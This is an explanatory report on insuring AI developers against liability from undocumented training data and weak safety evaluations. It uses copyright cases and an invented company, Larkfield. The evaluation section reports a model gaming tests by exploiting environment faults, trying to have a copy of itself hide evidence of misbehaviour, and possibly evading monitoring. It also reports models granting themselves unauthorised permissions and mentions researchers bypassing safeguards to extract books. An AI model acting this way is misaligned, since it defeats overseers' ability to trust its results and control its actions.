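# Insuring AI Developers Against Liability from Unverified Training Data and Evaluation Gaps

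## What is being insured, and who takes part

Liability insurance pays for harm that the policyholder causes to other people. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) buy it, as builders and surgeons do, because somebody may sue them. But an AI developer often knows when it applies for cover that it cannot answer a question on which its liability depends. For example, it may have no record of how it got the books and articles it used to train a model, or it may have tested a product only a few thousand times before releasing it to customers who will run it a million times.

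An *unverified gap* is a fact relevant to liability that the developer knows it has not established. Some gaps concern *provenance*, the record of where training data came from, how the developer obtained it and what legal basis the developer has for using it. Others are *evaluation gaps*, which are differences between what a model's tests show and what one would need to know to predict its behaviour in use.

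A gap costs the developer nothing until somebody brings a claim. *A Guide to AI Risk Management and Insurance for Modern Companies*, which two practising lawyers, Gardner and Rubin, wrote for founders and executives, describes several ways this can happen. An author may sue the developer for copying a book in training. A rights-holder may sue a customer over the model's output, and the customer may then seek to recover its losses from the developer under an indemnity, a clause in which one party agrees to bear the other's losses. Gardner and Rubin consider broad indemnities particularly risky where the model was trained on data of uncertain provenance. A customer who loses money because the product failed may also claim that the developer was negligent or broke a promise about how well the product would work.

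Gardner and Rubin regard most of this as old risks in new circumstances. In their view, firms have always been negligent towards customers, and a model's invented answer is another form of that negligence. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, see a bigger change. They argue that conventional software typically behaves the same way each time and within a fixed scope, whereas an AI agent (a system that takes an instruction in ordinary language, makes a plan and acts on it with little or no supervision) accepts open-ended requests. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, and so has a commercial interest in arguing that AI needs its own cover. The argument is still a good one for evaluation gaps, because tests predict the behaviour of a deterministic program far more reliably than that of an agent.

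### How a liability policy works

A firm whose software plans deliveries for shops might pay an insurer a *premium*, the price of the cover, at the start of the year. In return, the insurer promises to pay for claims against the firm up to a *limit* of, say, $2m. The firm itself pays the first $100,000 of a loss, called the *retention*. If the software sends a retailer's vans out on the wrong days and the retailer claims $600,000, the firm pays $100,000 and the insurer pays $500,000. If the claim were $3m, the insurer would pay its full $2m and the firm would pay $1m, made up of the $100,000 retention and the remaining $900,000.

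The limit typically applies to the total of all claims in a policy year, as Trout and colleagues explain, so after the June payment the firm has $1.5m of cover left until it renews. Many policies also cap single claims or particular kinds of loss. The insured usually handles the claim itself and pays its own lawyers while the loss is within the retention.

An *exclusion* removes a stated kind of loss from cover. If the firm's policy excludes losses that AI causes, and an AI model planned the deliveries, the insurer owes nothing. *Affirmative AI cover* is insurance that names AI-caused losses as covered. If a policy neither names nor excludes them, the insured has at most *silent AI cover*, and the insurer may have to pay for a risk it never priced. Policies also contain *insurance conditions*, which are things the insured must do or keep true for cover to begin or continue, or for the insurer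 to pay. People in the trade sometimes call these warranties, so they can be confused with a *contractual warranty*, which is a promise in a contract of sale, investment or supply that a stated fact is true.

Most professional liability insurance is *claims-made*, including the errors and omissions (E&O) cover that technology firms buy against faulty products and services. According to IRMI's *claims-made policy*, an entry in an insurance publisher's glossary, the policy that pays is the one in force when the claimant makes the claim, whenever the wrongful act took place. If the policy has a *retroactive date*, the insurer does not pay for acts before it. Many insurers also require the insured to report the claim before the term ends or within an agreed extension. IRMI's *Possible dangers lurking in claims made policy forms* paraphrases this stricter wording. NAIC's *Glossary of Insurance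 Terms*, from the association of US insurance regulators, defines claims-made cover more narrowly, requiring both the event and the claim to fall within the term. That definition fits only a policy whose retroactive date is its first day.

For training data, the retroactive date can determine whether a claim is covered. Suppose a developer copied a set of books in 2023 and an author first sues in 2027. A claims-made policy for 2027 can cover the claim if its retroactive date is in 2022 and no other term excludes it, but not if its retroactive date is 1 January 2027.

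A developer can incur legal costs even when it defeats a claim. An insurer with a duty to defend must provide the insured's defence. IRMI's *duty to defend* stresses that the insured generally needs to show only a potential for cover to trigger this duty, so the insurer may have to defend a claim that the policy turns out not to cover. Some policies contain a weaker promise, under which the insured runs its own defence and the insurer reimburses the cost. The difference matters to a developer with an undocumented corpus (the body of data on which it trained its model), because its lawyers may have to reconstruct the corpus's history without records.

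### The parties

The developer buys the cover and is the *insured*. Trout and colleagues distinguish foundation model providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which train general-purpose models, from downstream developers such as Cursor and Harvey, which build agents on those models. A downstream developer can have a provenance gap even if it collected no data itself. Gardner and Rubin warn that it may inherit liability for a supplier's improperly sourced data if it has no clear contractual promises from that supplier and no right to audit.

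The developer's customers use the product in their own businesses. They are likely claimants, and their contracts may also require the developer to carry insurance. Authors and publishers whose works are in the training data have signed no contract and may not know that the developer exists.

A *broker* collects quotations from insurers and finds the cover. Brokers act for the customer, but the insurer that makes the sale pays their commission, as NAIC notes. Gardner and Rubin advise founders to work out the coverage limit with their broker and to have the broker press insurers on unclear terms.

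The *underwriter* is the person or firm that decides whether to insure a risk, at what price and on what terms. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, says that underwriters of AI risks often rely on simulated tests of how likely errors are. Some underwriters work for an insurer, and others work for a *managing general agent* (MGA), a firm that underwrites with an insurer's capital. The insurer authorizes the MGA to accept risks, set terms and sometimes handle claims. MGAs are common in new fields, where an insurer may lack the technical staff to judge a risk.

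One example is Armilla, which the insurance marketplace Lloyd's of London presents in *Armilla AI* as the first managing general agent (MGA) dedicated solely to AI liability. The profile reads like the company's own marketing copy. The insurer Chaucer has paired its cyber and technology policy with a separate AI liability policy that Armilla underwrites and Lloyd's backs. An arrangement like this brings in expertise, but it separates the people who judge the risk from those who pay when the judgment is wrong.

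A *reinsurer* insures insurers. By passing on part of a risk, an insurer can write a larger policy than it could safely carry alone. It may reinsure a single policy or a whole class of business. Reinsurers worry most about *accumulation*, in which one cause produces many losses at once, whether under many policies or under one. For example, a fault in a model that hundreds of insured companies depend on would cause losses under many policies at once. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, also sells its own policy against errors by AI models.

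### Three states of knowledge

When a developer applies for cover, anything that may later cost it money is a known defect, an unverified gap, or a danger nobody has thought of.

A *known defect* is a fault the developer has already found. For example, its engineers may have seen the agent pay an invoice twice whenever a supplier changes banks, or they may have an old email showing that the books came from a pirate library. The developer can repair the agent or remove the books, and an underwriter can ask what the developer has done. If a loss is already certain or substantially certain, it can't be insured under the known-loss rule.

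A danger nobody has thought of is easier to insure. Because the developer cannot conceal it and the underwriter cannot exclude it by name, neither has an advantage over the other. Insurers have always carried some of this risk, and their premiums include a charge for it.

With an unverified gap the developer can write down precisely what is missing, and the underwriter can read the description and understand it. Neither can put a dependable probability on the loss. Trout and colleagues list the usual tests of whether a risk is insurable:

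- there are many similar and independent exposures
- losses are accidental
- each loss has a definite time, place, amount and cause
- one can calculate the chance of loss
- customers can afford the premium

An unverified gap fails most plainly on calculation, and a good description does not cure that.

Trout and colleagues give two reasons why an insurer can learn little from what similar gaps have cost other developers. First, developers differ too much. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from models of comparable capability and age, the results varied dramatically from company to company, apparently because of differences in safeguards, so an industry average is a poor guide to any one applicant. Second, the technology changes too fast. The length of task that coding agents can complete unaided has been doubling roughly every four months, and a developer may alter its product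 several times within a policy year, so last year's claims may concern a product that no longer exists.

These reasons apply more strongly to evaluation gaps than to provenance. Whether the developer obtained a book lawfully depends on what it did years ago, and more years of operation will not reveal where an old file came from. It remains uncertain whether anyone will find out, whether anyone will sue and how a court will rule.

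The gap also distorts behaviour before and after a developer buys cover. Developers with the worst records have the most to gain from cover at an average price, which is *adverse selection*. Once covered, a developer has less reason to look for the missing facts, which is *moral hazard*. Finding receipts for the books would close the gap, but tracing the books to a pirate site would turn it into a known defect that the next underwriter will ask about. A developer that suspects the books were pirated therefore has a motive not to look.

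### The worked example

Larkfield is an invented developer, and its figures are also invented. It trained its own model and sells an agent that pays suppliers' invoices for business customers. A *run* is one task, from the instruction to the finished payment. A *costly failure* is a run that leaves a customer with a loss worth claiming for.

| Larkfield (all figures invented) | |
|---|---|
| Copyrighted works in the corpus with no record of how Larkfield acquired them | 20,000 |
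| Test runs of the agent, none with a costly failure | 3,000 |
| Expected runs a year in use | 1,000,000 |
| Limit that Larkfield wants | $25m |
| Retention | $5m |
| Price at which a buyer may later acquire the company | $400m |

The insurer would pay the part of a covered loss between $5m and $30m. Larkfield would bear all of a $4m loss. It would pay $5m of an $18m loss, and the insurer would pay the other $13m. The insurer would pay $25m of a $40m loss, and Larkfield would pay the first $5m and the last $10m. A $25m limit is realistic, since Chaucer advertises dedicated AI limits of $25m or more per organisation. However, the largest developers want far more cover than insurers will sell.

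The 20,000 works may be one large risk rather than 20,000 small ones. If an employee downloaded them all from one place in one afternoon, Larkfield is either in the right about all of them or in the wrong about all of them. If they came from publishers, libraries and scraped websites over several years, some are probably fine and others not. Larkfield does not know which happened. That uncertainty is part of the gap, and it affects the size of a possible loss as much as its likelihood.

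The agent's clean test record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each run has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of a costly failure, the probability of seeing none in 3,000 tests is 0.9999^3,000, or about 74%. Yet at that rate Larkfield's customers would suffer about 100 costly failures a year. At a rate of one in a million, they would suffer about one a year, and the tests would most likely still show no failures. These estimates assume that customers use the agent much as the testers did, which Larkfield has not established.

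How much Larkfield pays also depends on how the policy counts claims. Suppose 100 failures cost customers $100,000 each, for a total of $10m. If a $5m retention applies to each failure as a separate claim, Larkfield pays the full $10m. If the policy treats failures with a common cause as one claim, Larkfield pays $5m and the insurer pays the other $5m.

The possible sale of Larkfield brings in a different kind of insurance. Anyone paying $400m for the company will want contractual warranties from the seller, including one that Larkfield has the right to use its training data. The buyer usually takes out *representations and warranties insurance* (RWI), called W&I insurance in Britain and Europe, which covers loss if such a statement proves untrue. Larkfield's customers may ask for a *performance warranty*, in which Larkfield promises that the agent will meet a stated measure of accuracy or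 reliability, and an insurer may back that promise too.

To arrange this cover, Larkfield first describes its two gaps, in the corpus and in the tests, precisely enough for an outsider to understand them. The underwriter then decides whether each gap is insurable, and the broker looks for suitable liability or warranty cover. The underwriter checks Larkfield's evidence before offering terms, which include a price and conditions Larkfield must meet while the cover lasts. If there is a claim, the insurer and Larkfield have to settle whether the policy covers a loss from a gap that both knew about when they signed.

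## Describing gaps in training-data provenance

If Larkfield tells an underwriter only that it is unsure about some of its data, the underwriter can do little except refuse or guess. A usable description has one entry for each dataset. Larkfield's entry for its 20,000 undocumented works might look like this:

| Field | Larkfield's entry |
|---|---|
| Dataset | 20,000 copyrighted works in the corpus of the current model |
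| Known | The titles; that the model trained on these files; that Larkfield still holds copies |
| Missing | Who obtained each file, when and from where; whether Larkfield paid for it or had a licence; whether the files share one source |
| What would settle it | Receipts, licences, download logs, messages between the staff who built the corpus, or a match between the files and a pirate library's catalogue |
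| Who could sue, and for what | Authors and publishers, for obtaining and keeping the copies, for copying them in training, and for output that reproduces them; customers, under an indemnity |
| Not yet checked | How many of the works have a US copyright registration, and from what date |

An entry should separate what the developer has observed from what it infers. "We searched the accounts and found no receipts" is an observation, and "we did not buy the books" is an inference. The entry should also record where the developer looked. If Larkfield's accounts are complete and show no payment to any bookseller, a purchase becomes less likely, but if nobody has opened the accounts, the underwriter has learned nothing about whether Larkfield bought the books.

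The missing date matters because it determines whether the copying happened before a policy's retroactive date and, in the United States, helps determine how much an author can claim.

### How the records go missing

A web crawler, the program that collects pages for a corpus, usually stores each page's address and the time of its visit. This record shows where a text was, but not who owned it or whether the site had any right to publish it. The crawler records a pirated novel on a personal home page the same way it records any other page. Developers then lose more information about sources when they clean the data. When the same article appears on a newspaper's site and on a site that copied it, the cleaning software keeps one version and may discard the newspaper's, along with its address.

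Many developers also start from collections that someone else assembled. The Pile, a public training set that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020, included Books3, a set of nearly 200,000 books from a pirate site. Developers who downloaded The Pile received those books as part of a respectable research dataset.

Licence labels are unreliable too. *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre et al., 2024) traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their origins and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%. Even a correctly copied licence covers only what the licensor had the right to license.

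A developer that buys data from a vendor often gets a contractual warranty that the data is clean but no record to support it, and the vendor may have bought the data from somebody else. In that case, the entry should name the vendor, quote the warranty and note whether the vendor could afford to honour it.

Synthetic data, which one model generates to train another, can have a gap in its provenance even when its creation is well documented. The developer may know which model generated each sentence, and when, but not what that model was trained on. If the older model reproduces a memorised passage, the passage enters the new corpus labelled as synthetic. The older model's owner may also forbid customers to train competing models on its output, which adds a possible contract claim.

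### What a finished model can reveal

Larkfield cannot recover the missing records from its model. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the model so that it predicts text better, but leaves no index of the texts used. Researchers have two ways to look for traces of those texts.

*Membership inference* tests whether a particular item was in the training set. A model tends to predict text it has trained on slightly better than unseen text, so the tester measures how well it predicts the item and compares the result with the level expected for unseen text. That level is hard to estimate because a novel that is formulaic, or that reviewers quote heavily, is easy to predict even if it was not in the training set.

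Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many reference models to make their membership inference attack as strong as possible. The attack still scored below 0.7 in practical settings, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score is the probability that the attack ranks a randomly chosen training item as more likely to be training data than a randomly chosen item from outside the training set.

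A weak test produces many false positives when most of the items tested were never in the training set. Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 books, and a model trained on 1,000 of them. If the test flags 20% of the books that were in the set and 1% of those that were not, it flags 200 books correctly and 90 wrongly. Nearly a third of the flagged books were not in the set, and the test misses 800 that were.

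In a real dispute, the publisher would not even know that the rate of false accusations was 1%. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. Measuring that rate would require the same model trained without the disputed book, which nobody outside the developer can produce.

*Extraction* gives much better evidence when it works. The tester supplies a passage from a book and checks whether the model continues it word for word. A long exact continuation is so unlikely by chance that the model almost certainly trained on the text, though possibly on a copy quoted somewhere else. Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter book. They also found that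 the largest models had not memorised most of the books tested, so a failed extraction is weak evidence that a book was absent from the training data.

Safeguards also make the result harder to interpret. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered about 96% of the same Harry Potter book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. They recovered about 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue. The low figure may reflect the refusals as much as the training data.

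Neither membership tests nor extraction can show where a copy came from, since a bought book and a pirated one contain the same words. Larkfield already knows that the 20,000 works are in its corpus, so it doesn't need a membership test. Extraction would help it estimate the risk of infringing output. The stored files are more likely than the model to show where the works came from, because they may carry a scanner's marks or match a pirate library's catalogue. Even a sample of the files could help.

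### Five routes to a claim

A single dataset can lead to several kinds of claim, and evidence that defeats one may be useless against another. If Larkfield found receipts for all 20,000 works, it would have a strong defense against claims about how it acquired them, but the receipts would not help against a claim by an author whose pages the model reproduces.

*Unlawful acquisition* concerns how the developer got its copies. It can be liable for downloading pirated books that it never used for training.

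*Copying in training* concerns what the developer did next. In the United States the main defence is fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Whether it applies depends on, among other things, the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the work. Judges reached different results in 2025. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a judge rejected the defence for a company that had used a competitor's legal summaries to build a rival research tool, which was not generative AI. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge accepted it because the authors had brought too little evidence of harm to their market, but he warned that authors with better evidence could often win. Konnath (2026) reported in *Anthropic Pushes Fair Use Defense In Music Cos.' IP Fight* that Anthropic asked a California judge in April 2026 to find its training on copyrighted material transformative. In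 October Anthropic still told investors that the application of copyright law to training "has not been authoritatively resolved" (quoted in ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*).

*Infringing output* concerns what the model produces for users. US music publishers may pursue a claim that Anthropic is responsible when Claude's users generate copyrighted lyrics, according to Music Business Worldwide. The Munich Regional Court went further in November 2025, when it ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, over the lyrics of nine songs. The court held that a model which had memorised the lyrics contained copies of them, that the European exception for text and data mining did not excuse those copies, and that OpenAI rather than its users was responsible for the output.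 The first-instance ruling was open to appeal. If other courts follow it, a successful extraction would help to prove that the model contains infringing copies, as well as show what it trained on.

*Breach of website terms* is a contract claim, so the claimant does not need to own the copyright. A site can sue a developer for collecting content against its rules even if users wrote all of that content.

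*Privacy* claims come from the people the data describes or from regulators. European data-protection law, for example, requires a legal basis for processing personal data. A receipt showing that a developer bought a book does not establish a legal basis for processing data about the living people named in it.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

The lawsuit that most clearly shows what missing provenance can cost began in 2024, when the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic. To build its library, the company bought millions of print books, stripped off the bindings and scanned the pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026). It also downloaded more than seven million digital copies from two pirate collections, Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi).

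In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that scanning the purchased books was fair use and that training Claude on books was "exceedingly transformative" and also fair use, but he refused the defence for the pirated library. According to Liberal.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek news report on the ruling, he doubted that any defendant could show it needed to download from pirate sites what it could have bought. The developer bears the burden of showing this, so a developer that has lost its records starts at a disadvantage.

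Lawyers and reporters have described the ruling on piracy differently. In *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025), a note to clients, the law firm Ropes & Gray interprets the ruling as rejecting fair use for any use of pirated works. A Reuters report in The Indian Express, *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*, describes the violation more narrowly, as saving the books to a "central library" that Anthropic would not necessarily use for training. On the narrower reading, a developer that downloaded only the works it trained on, and then deleted them, could still argue fair use. An underwriter would be unwise to rely on that argument, since no trial tested it.

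The trial on damages was due in December 2025. Ropes & Gray put Anthropic's possible exposure in the tens of billions of dollars, and Reuters put it in the hundreds of billions. Different counts of eligible works can account for the gap. Seven million works at $30,000 each come to $210bn, while the 482,460 works that the settlement eventually covered come to about $72bn even at the legal maximum of $150,000.

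The parties settled in August 2025 for $1.5bn, or about $3,000 a work. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the deal on July 20, 2026, in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent. Its US copyright also had to be registered within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. These tests and the removal of duplicates help explain why seven million files yielded fewer than half a million eligible works.

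Owners claimed 440,490 of the works, or 91.3%. *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), from Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about bad deals, reproduces a calculation that about $3,127 remains for each claimed work after fees and costs. The judge cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.6m. Three appeals followed in August 2026, two from law firms over fees and one from a class member who objects, among other things, to the exclusion of unregistered books.

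Anthropic's $1.5bn settlement released it from fewer claims than the amount might suggest. The class gave up claims about past pirating and copying of the listed works, but kept any claims about Claude's output and about Anthropic's conduct from August 25, 2025 onward. Owners of unlisted works gave up no claims. Anthropic kept its models, and one lawyer told Bloomberg Law (*Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*) that the company seemed to have won by having to delete only the data.

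The court also counted 350 valid opt-outs covering 1,802 works. At the settlement rate, those owners turned down about $5.4m. At the legal maximum, their works could bring $270m, so fewer than 0.4% of the works could in theory add 18% to the bill. More than 100 authors have since sued over nearly 500 works, according to the EIN Presswire press release *shakespeare v anthropic 100 authors sue ai giant* (2026).

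### How one case leads to the next

Music publishers first sued Anthropic in October 2023 over about 500 works, as Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO* recounts. In August 2025 they asked to add a piracy claim. According to Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers Want to Add Download Claim to Anthropic AI Suit* (2025), they said they had learned of the pirate downloads only from a July order in Bartz, a class action by authors. The judge refused, so they filed a separate suit in January 2026, which PPC Land's *music publishers sue anthropic for 3 billion over pirated songs* describes. It covers more than 20,000 compositions, about 40 times as many works as the first suit, and the publishers say damages could exceed $3bn. The authors' class action had exposed a provenance problem that also affected music publishers.

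Claimants can sue without the developer's records. The music company BMG (2026) relied on "publicly available information" in its complaint and made much of its case "upon information and belief", the phrase US lawyers use for what they suspect but cannot yet prove.

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must lodge before selling shares to the US public, on October 26, 2026, and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 17. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead* summarises the disputes that Anthropic disclosed, and between them they use most of the routes above:

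| Claimants | Main allegations |
|---|---|
| Authors and publishers who opted out of Bartz | Copyright infringement; removal of copyright information |
| Universal, Sony, Warner Chappell and other music publishers | Copying lyrics and compositions in training and output; in some suits, unauthorised downloading and distribution, and bypassing technical protections |
| Canadian authors and the news publisher La Presse | Copying in training |
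| A group of Canadian news publishers | Copying from websites, breach of website terms, bypassing technical protections |
| Reddit | Breach of contract, interference with contract, unfair competition |

Anthropic disputes the allegations and intends to defend the cases. Other rights-holders have also demanded that it remove their content or explain how it used the content. The company did not estimate its total exposure, and probably could not have. An underwriter should not expect an estimate from Larkfield either, but can ask it to list possible claimants by route in the same way.

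### What the 20,000 works could cost

US copyright owners can choose *statutory damages*, a sum that the court sets within legal limits. Axios' *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property* (2026) points out that the owner does not have to prove any financial loss. The court awards one sum for each work, however many copies the developer made. The ordinary range is $750 to $30,000, and the maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

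The table shows the result if all 20,000 works qualified and Larkfield's policy covered the whole claim, with defence costs left out.

| Rate per work | Total | Larkfield pays | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $15m | $5m | $10m |
| $3,000 (Bartz settlement) | $60m | $35m | $25m |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $600m | $575m | $25m |
| $150,000 (wilful maximum) | $3bn | $2.975bn | $25m |

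At the ordinary maximum of $30,000 a work, the total bill exceeds the $400m that a buyer might pay for the whole company. The insurer's share stops rising once the total reaches $30m, which would happen at $1,500 a work. The likelihood of a successful claim therefore matters more to the insurer than whether the court awards $30,000 or $150,000 a work.

The Bartz rate is a useful reference point but a poor forecast, because the authors had already won important rulings, had strong evidence of the downloads, and were months from trial. Some lawyers told Bloomberg Law that they doubted the settlement would lead other cases to settle. A claimant against Larkfield would start with much less evidence, though they might find the rest in Larkfield's own files.

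Larkfield can narrow the range cheaply by checking registrations. An owner can generally claim statutory damages only if it registered the work before the infringement began, or within three months of first publication. If owners had registered only 8,000 of the 20,000 works in time, the totals would fall to $6m, $24m, $240m and $1.2bn. The other owners could still claim their actual losses and the developer's profits from the infringement, but they would have to prove them. The missing acquisition date limits this check too. If an owner registered a book in 2022, more than three months after publication, and Larkfield doesn't know whether it copied the book in 2021 or 2023, it cannot tell whether the owner can claim statutory damages.

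Counting works also takes care. Courthouse News Service's *Authors, publishers near final approval of $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement* (2026) reports an author's complaint that the Bartz list counted each registration as one work even when it covered several books. In music, one song can instead count as several works because, as Axios notes, different people may own its lyrics, composition and recording.

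The maximum is five times as high if the infringement was wilful. Courts generally treat an infringement as wilful if the infringer knew that it was infringing or recklessly disregarded the risk. Sony Music Publishing's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) therefore addresses what Anthropic's leaders knew as well as the downloads themselves. Sony and the other publishers allege that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, authorised and directed the downloading by his co-founder Benjamin Mann, and that both men knew it was illegal.

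Larkfield has no evidence that anyone knew the books were pirated, and missing records do not prove knowledge. However, the entry it writes for its underwriter will show when it recognised the gap. The entry cannot make copying done years earlier wilful, but if Larkfield trains its next model on the same files without investigating, a claimant can argue that it knew the risk and ignored it. Larkfield should therefore take legal advice before it writes the entry, and decide at the same time whether to stop using the files. The law on insurability determines whether an insurer may pay for wilful infringement at all.

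### What disclosure laws add

Two laws now require developers to publish information about their training data. Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the content it used for training, using a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. The provider names large public datasets, describes other sources by type, and lists the internet domains from which it scraped the most content. Most providers list the top 10% of domains, and smaller companies list fewer.

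California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to generative AI systems offered to people in the state. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the datasets' sources or owners and when the data was collected. They must also state whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, whether they bought or licensed it, and whether they used synthetic data.

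Neither law requires a developer to list individual works, provide receipts for them, or have an independent auditor check its summary before publication. A developer can name a website in its European summary without showing that the site had the right to publish what it hosted, and can disclose in California that its data includes copyrighted books without explaining how it got each one. Larkfield could therefore publish both documents without learning anything more about its 20,000 works.

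The summaries are useful to an underwriter mainly for comparison with a developer's insurance entries. If Larkfield has told the public that it licensed its books, but has stated in its insurance entry that it can find no licences, it has to explain the difference before anyone prices the risk. Authors can also read the summaries, and can start looking for their work in any dataset or domain named there.

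## Describing gaps in safety evaluation and deployment

Receipts could settle where Larkfield got its books, if they are found, but no document can establish how often its agent will make a costly mistake next year, because that depends partly on invoices that haven't been sent yet. Larkfield can only run tests and describe how they differ from what customers will do.

### What an evaluation measures

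A safety evaluation tests an AI system on a set of tasks under controlled conditions and scores the results by a rule. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether a model could break into a computer network if it tried. Others measure how a system tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold when someone tries to bypass them. Larkfield's testers measured behaviour by giving the agent sample invoices and checking the payments.

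A model's evaluation score depends on the model version, the instructions, the tools, the choice of tasks and the rule for counting a success. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the counting rule alone could greatly change a result. It was measuring the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, that a model completes half the time. Sol often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task ruled out. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and calculated the horizon in three ways.

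| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range the tests measure reliably |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the informative long tasks. METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on other scores that OpenAI supplied and on the general trend in AI capabilities. An underwriter who saw only the 11.3-hour figure would greatly overestimate how much the test had established.

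### Why a good result may not carry over to use

Testers can try only the situations they think of. Larkfield's testers may have used tidy invoices from regular suppliers, while its customers will upload photographs of crumpled ones and some invoices will come from fraudsters. Fraudsters make an average failure rate especially misleading, because they look for the rare input that fools the agent and then send it repeatedly. A test made up of single questions would also miss problems that develop over a long conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation went on.

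Testers may also miss something the model can do, which researchers call under-elicitation. A model may fail a task because the tester wrote poor instructions or withheld a useful tool, then succeed for a customer or attacker who writes better instructions or supplies the tool. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that, to reduce this risk, developers often test a model without the safeguards they put on the released product. If Larkfield's testers never asked the agent to change a supplier's bank details, their clean test results do not show that it can't.

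Some models recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. METR observed that Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI also told METR of incidents during internal use, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, since OpenAI's monitoring had caught it. But it warned that if a future model showed far fewer faults, it might only have learned to evade the monitoring. Ruling this out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test does not provide. An underwriter therefore can't simply treat fewer observed faults as a sign of lower risk.

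A model can also mistake real use for a test. In one of the incidents Anthropic investigated, Claude Mythos 5 correctly worked out that its actions would be an attack if the internet it had reached was real. The internet was real, but the model concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

Monitoring after release catches some of what tests miss, but often too late to prevent the loss. If Larkfield's software flags a double payment the next morning, the money may already have left the recipient's account. Anthropic has also warned investors that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior," as Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports.

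Even a perfect test covers only the version of the product that the developer tested. Larkfield might later retrain the model, connect the agent to customers' email, or raise the largest payment the agent can make without approval from $10,000 to $250,000. The higher limit could make a single failure 25 times as expensive, even if the failure rate stayed the same. A downstream developer may not control when its product changes, because its supplier can replace the underlying model. Anthropic has acknowledged that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company also told investors that models have been seen "granting themselves permissions they had not been given", Bloomberg Law reports. An underwriter should therefore ask what the agent can technically reach, as well as what Larkfield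 has authorised it to do.

### What 3,000 clean runs establish

Larkfield can calculate how high its failure rate could be despite the clean record. Suppose that every run has the same probability *p* of a costly failure and that the runs are independent. The probability that *n* runs all succeed is then (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls as *p* rises. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

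(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *n* × *p* is about 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For Larkfield, 3/3,000 is 0.1%, or about 1,000 costly failures if it does 1,000,000 runs in a year. If each cost a customer $100,000, the total would be $100m, far above the $30m at which Larkfield's cover would run out.

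| Test runs with no costly failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in 1,000,000 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The limit means that if the true rate were above 0.1%, Larkfield would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. It is not a forecast, and the true rate may be much lower.

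Bringing the limit down to one failure a year would take about 3 million runs without a failure, or three years of expected use. If a person spent one minute checking each payment, the checking would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Software could check many of the payments, but Larkfield would need evidence that the software catches the failures.

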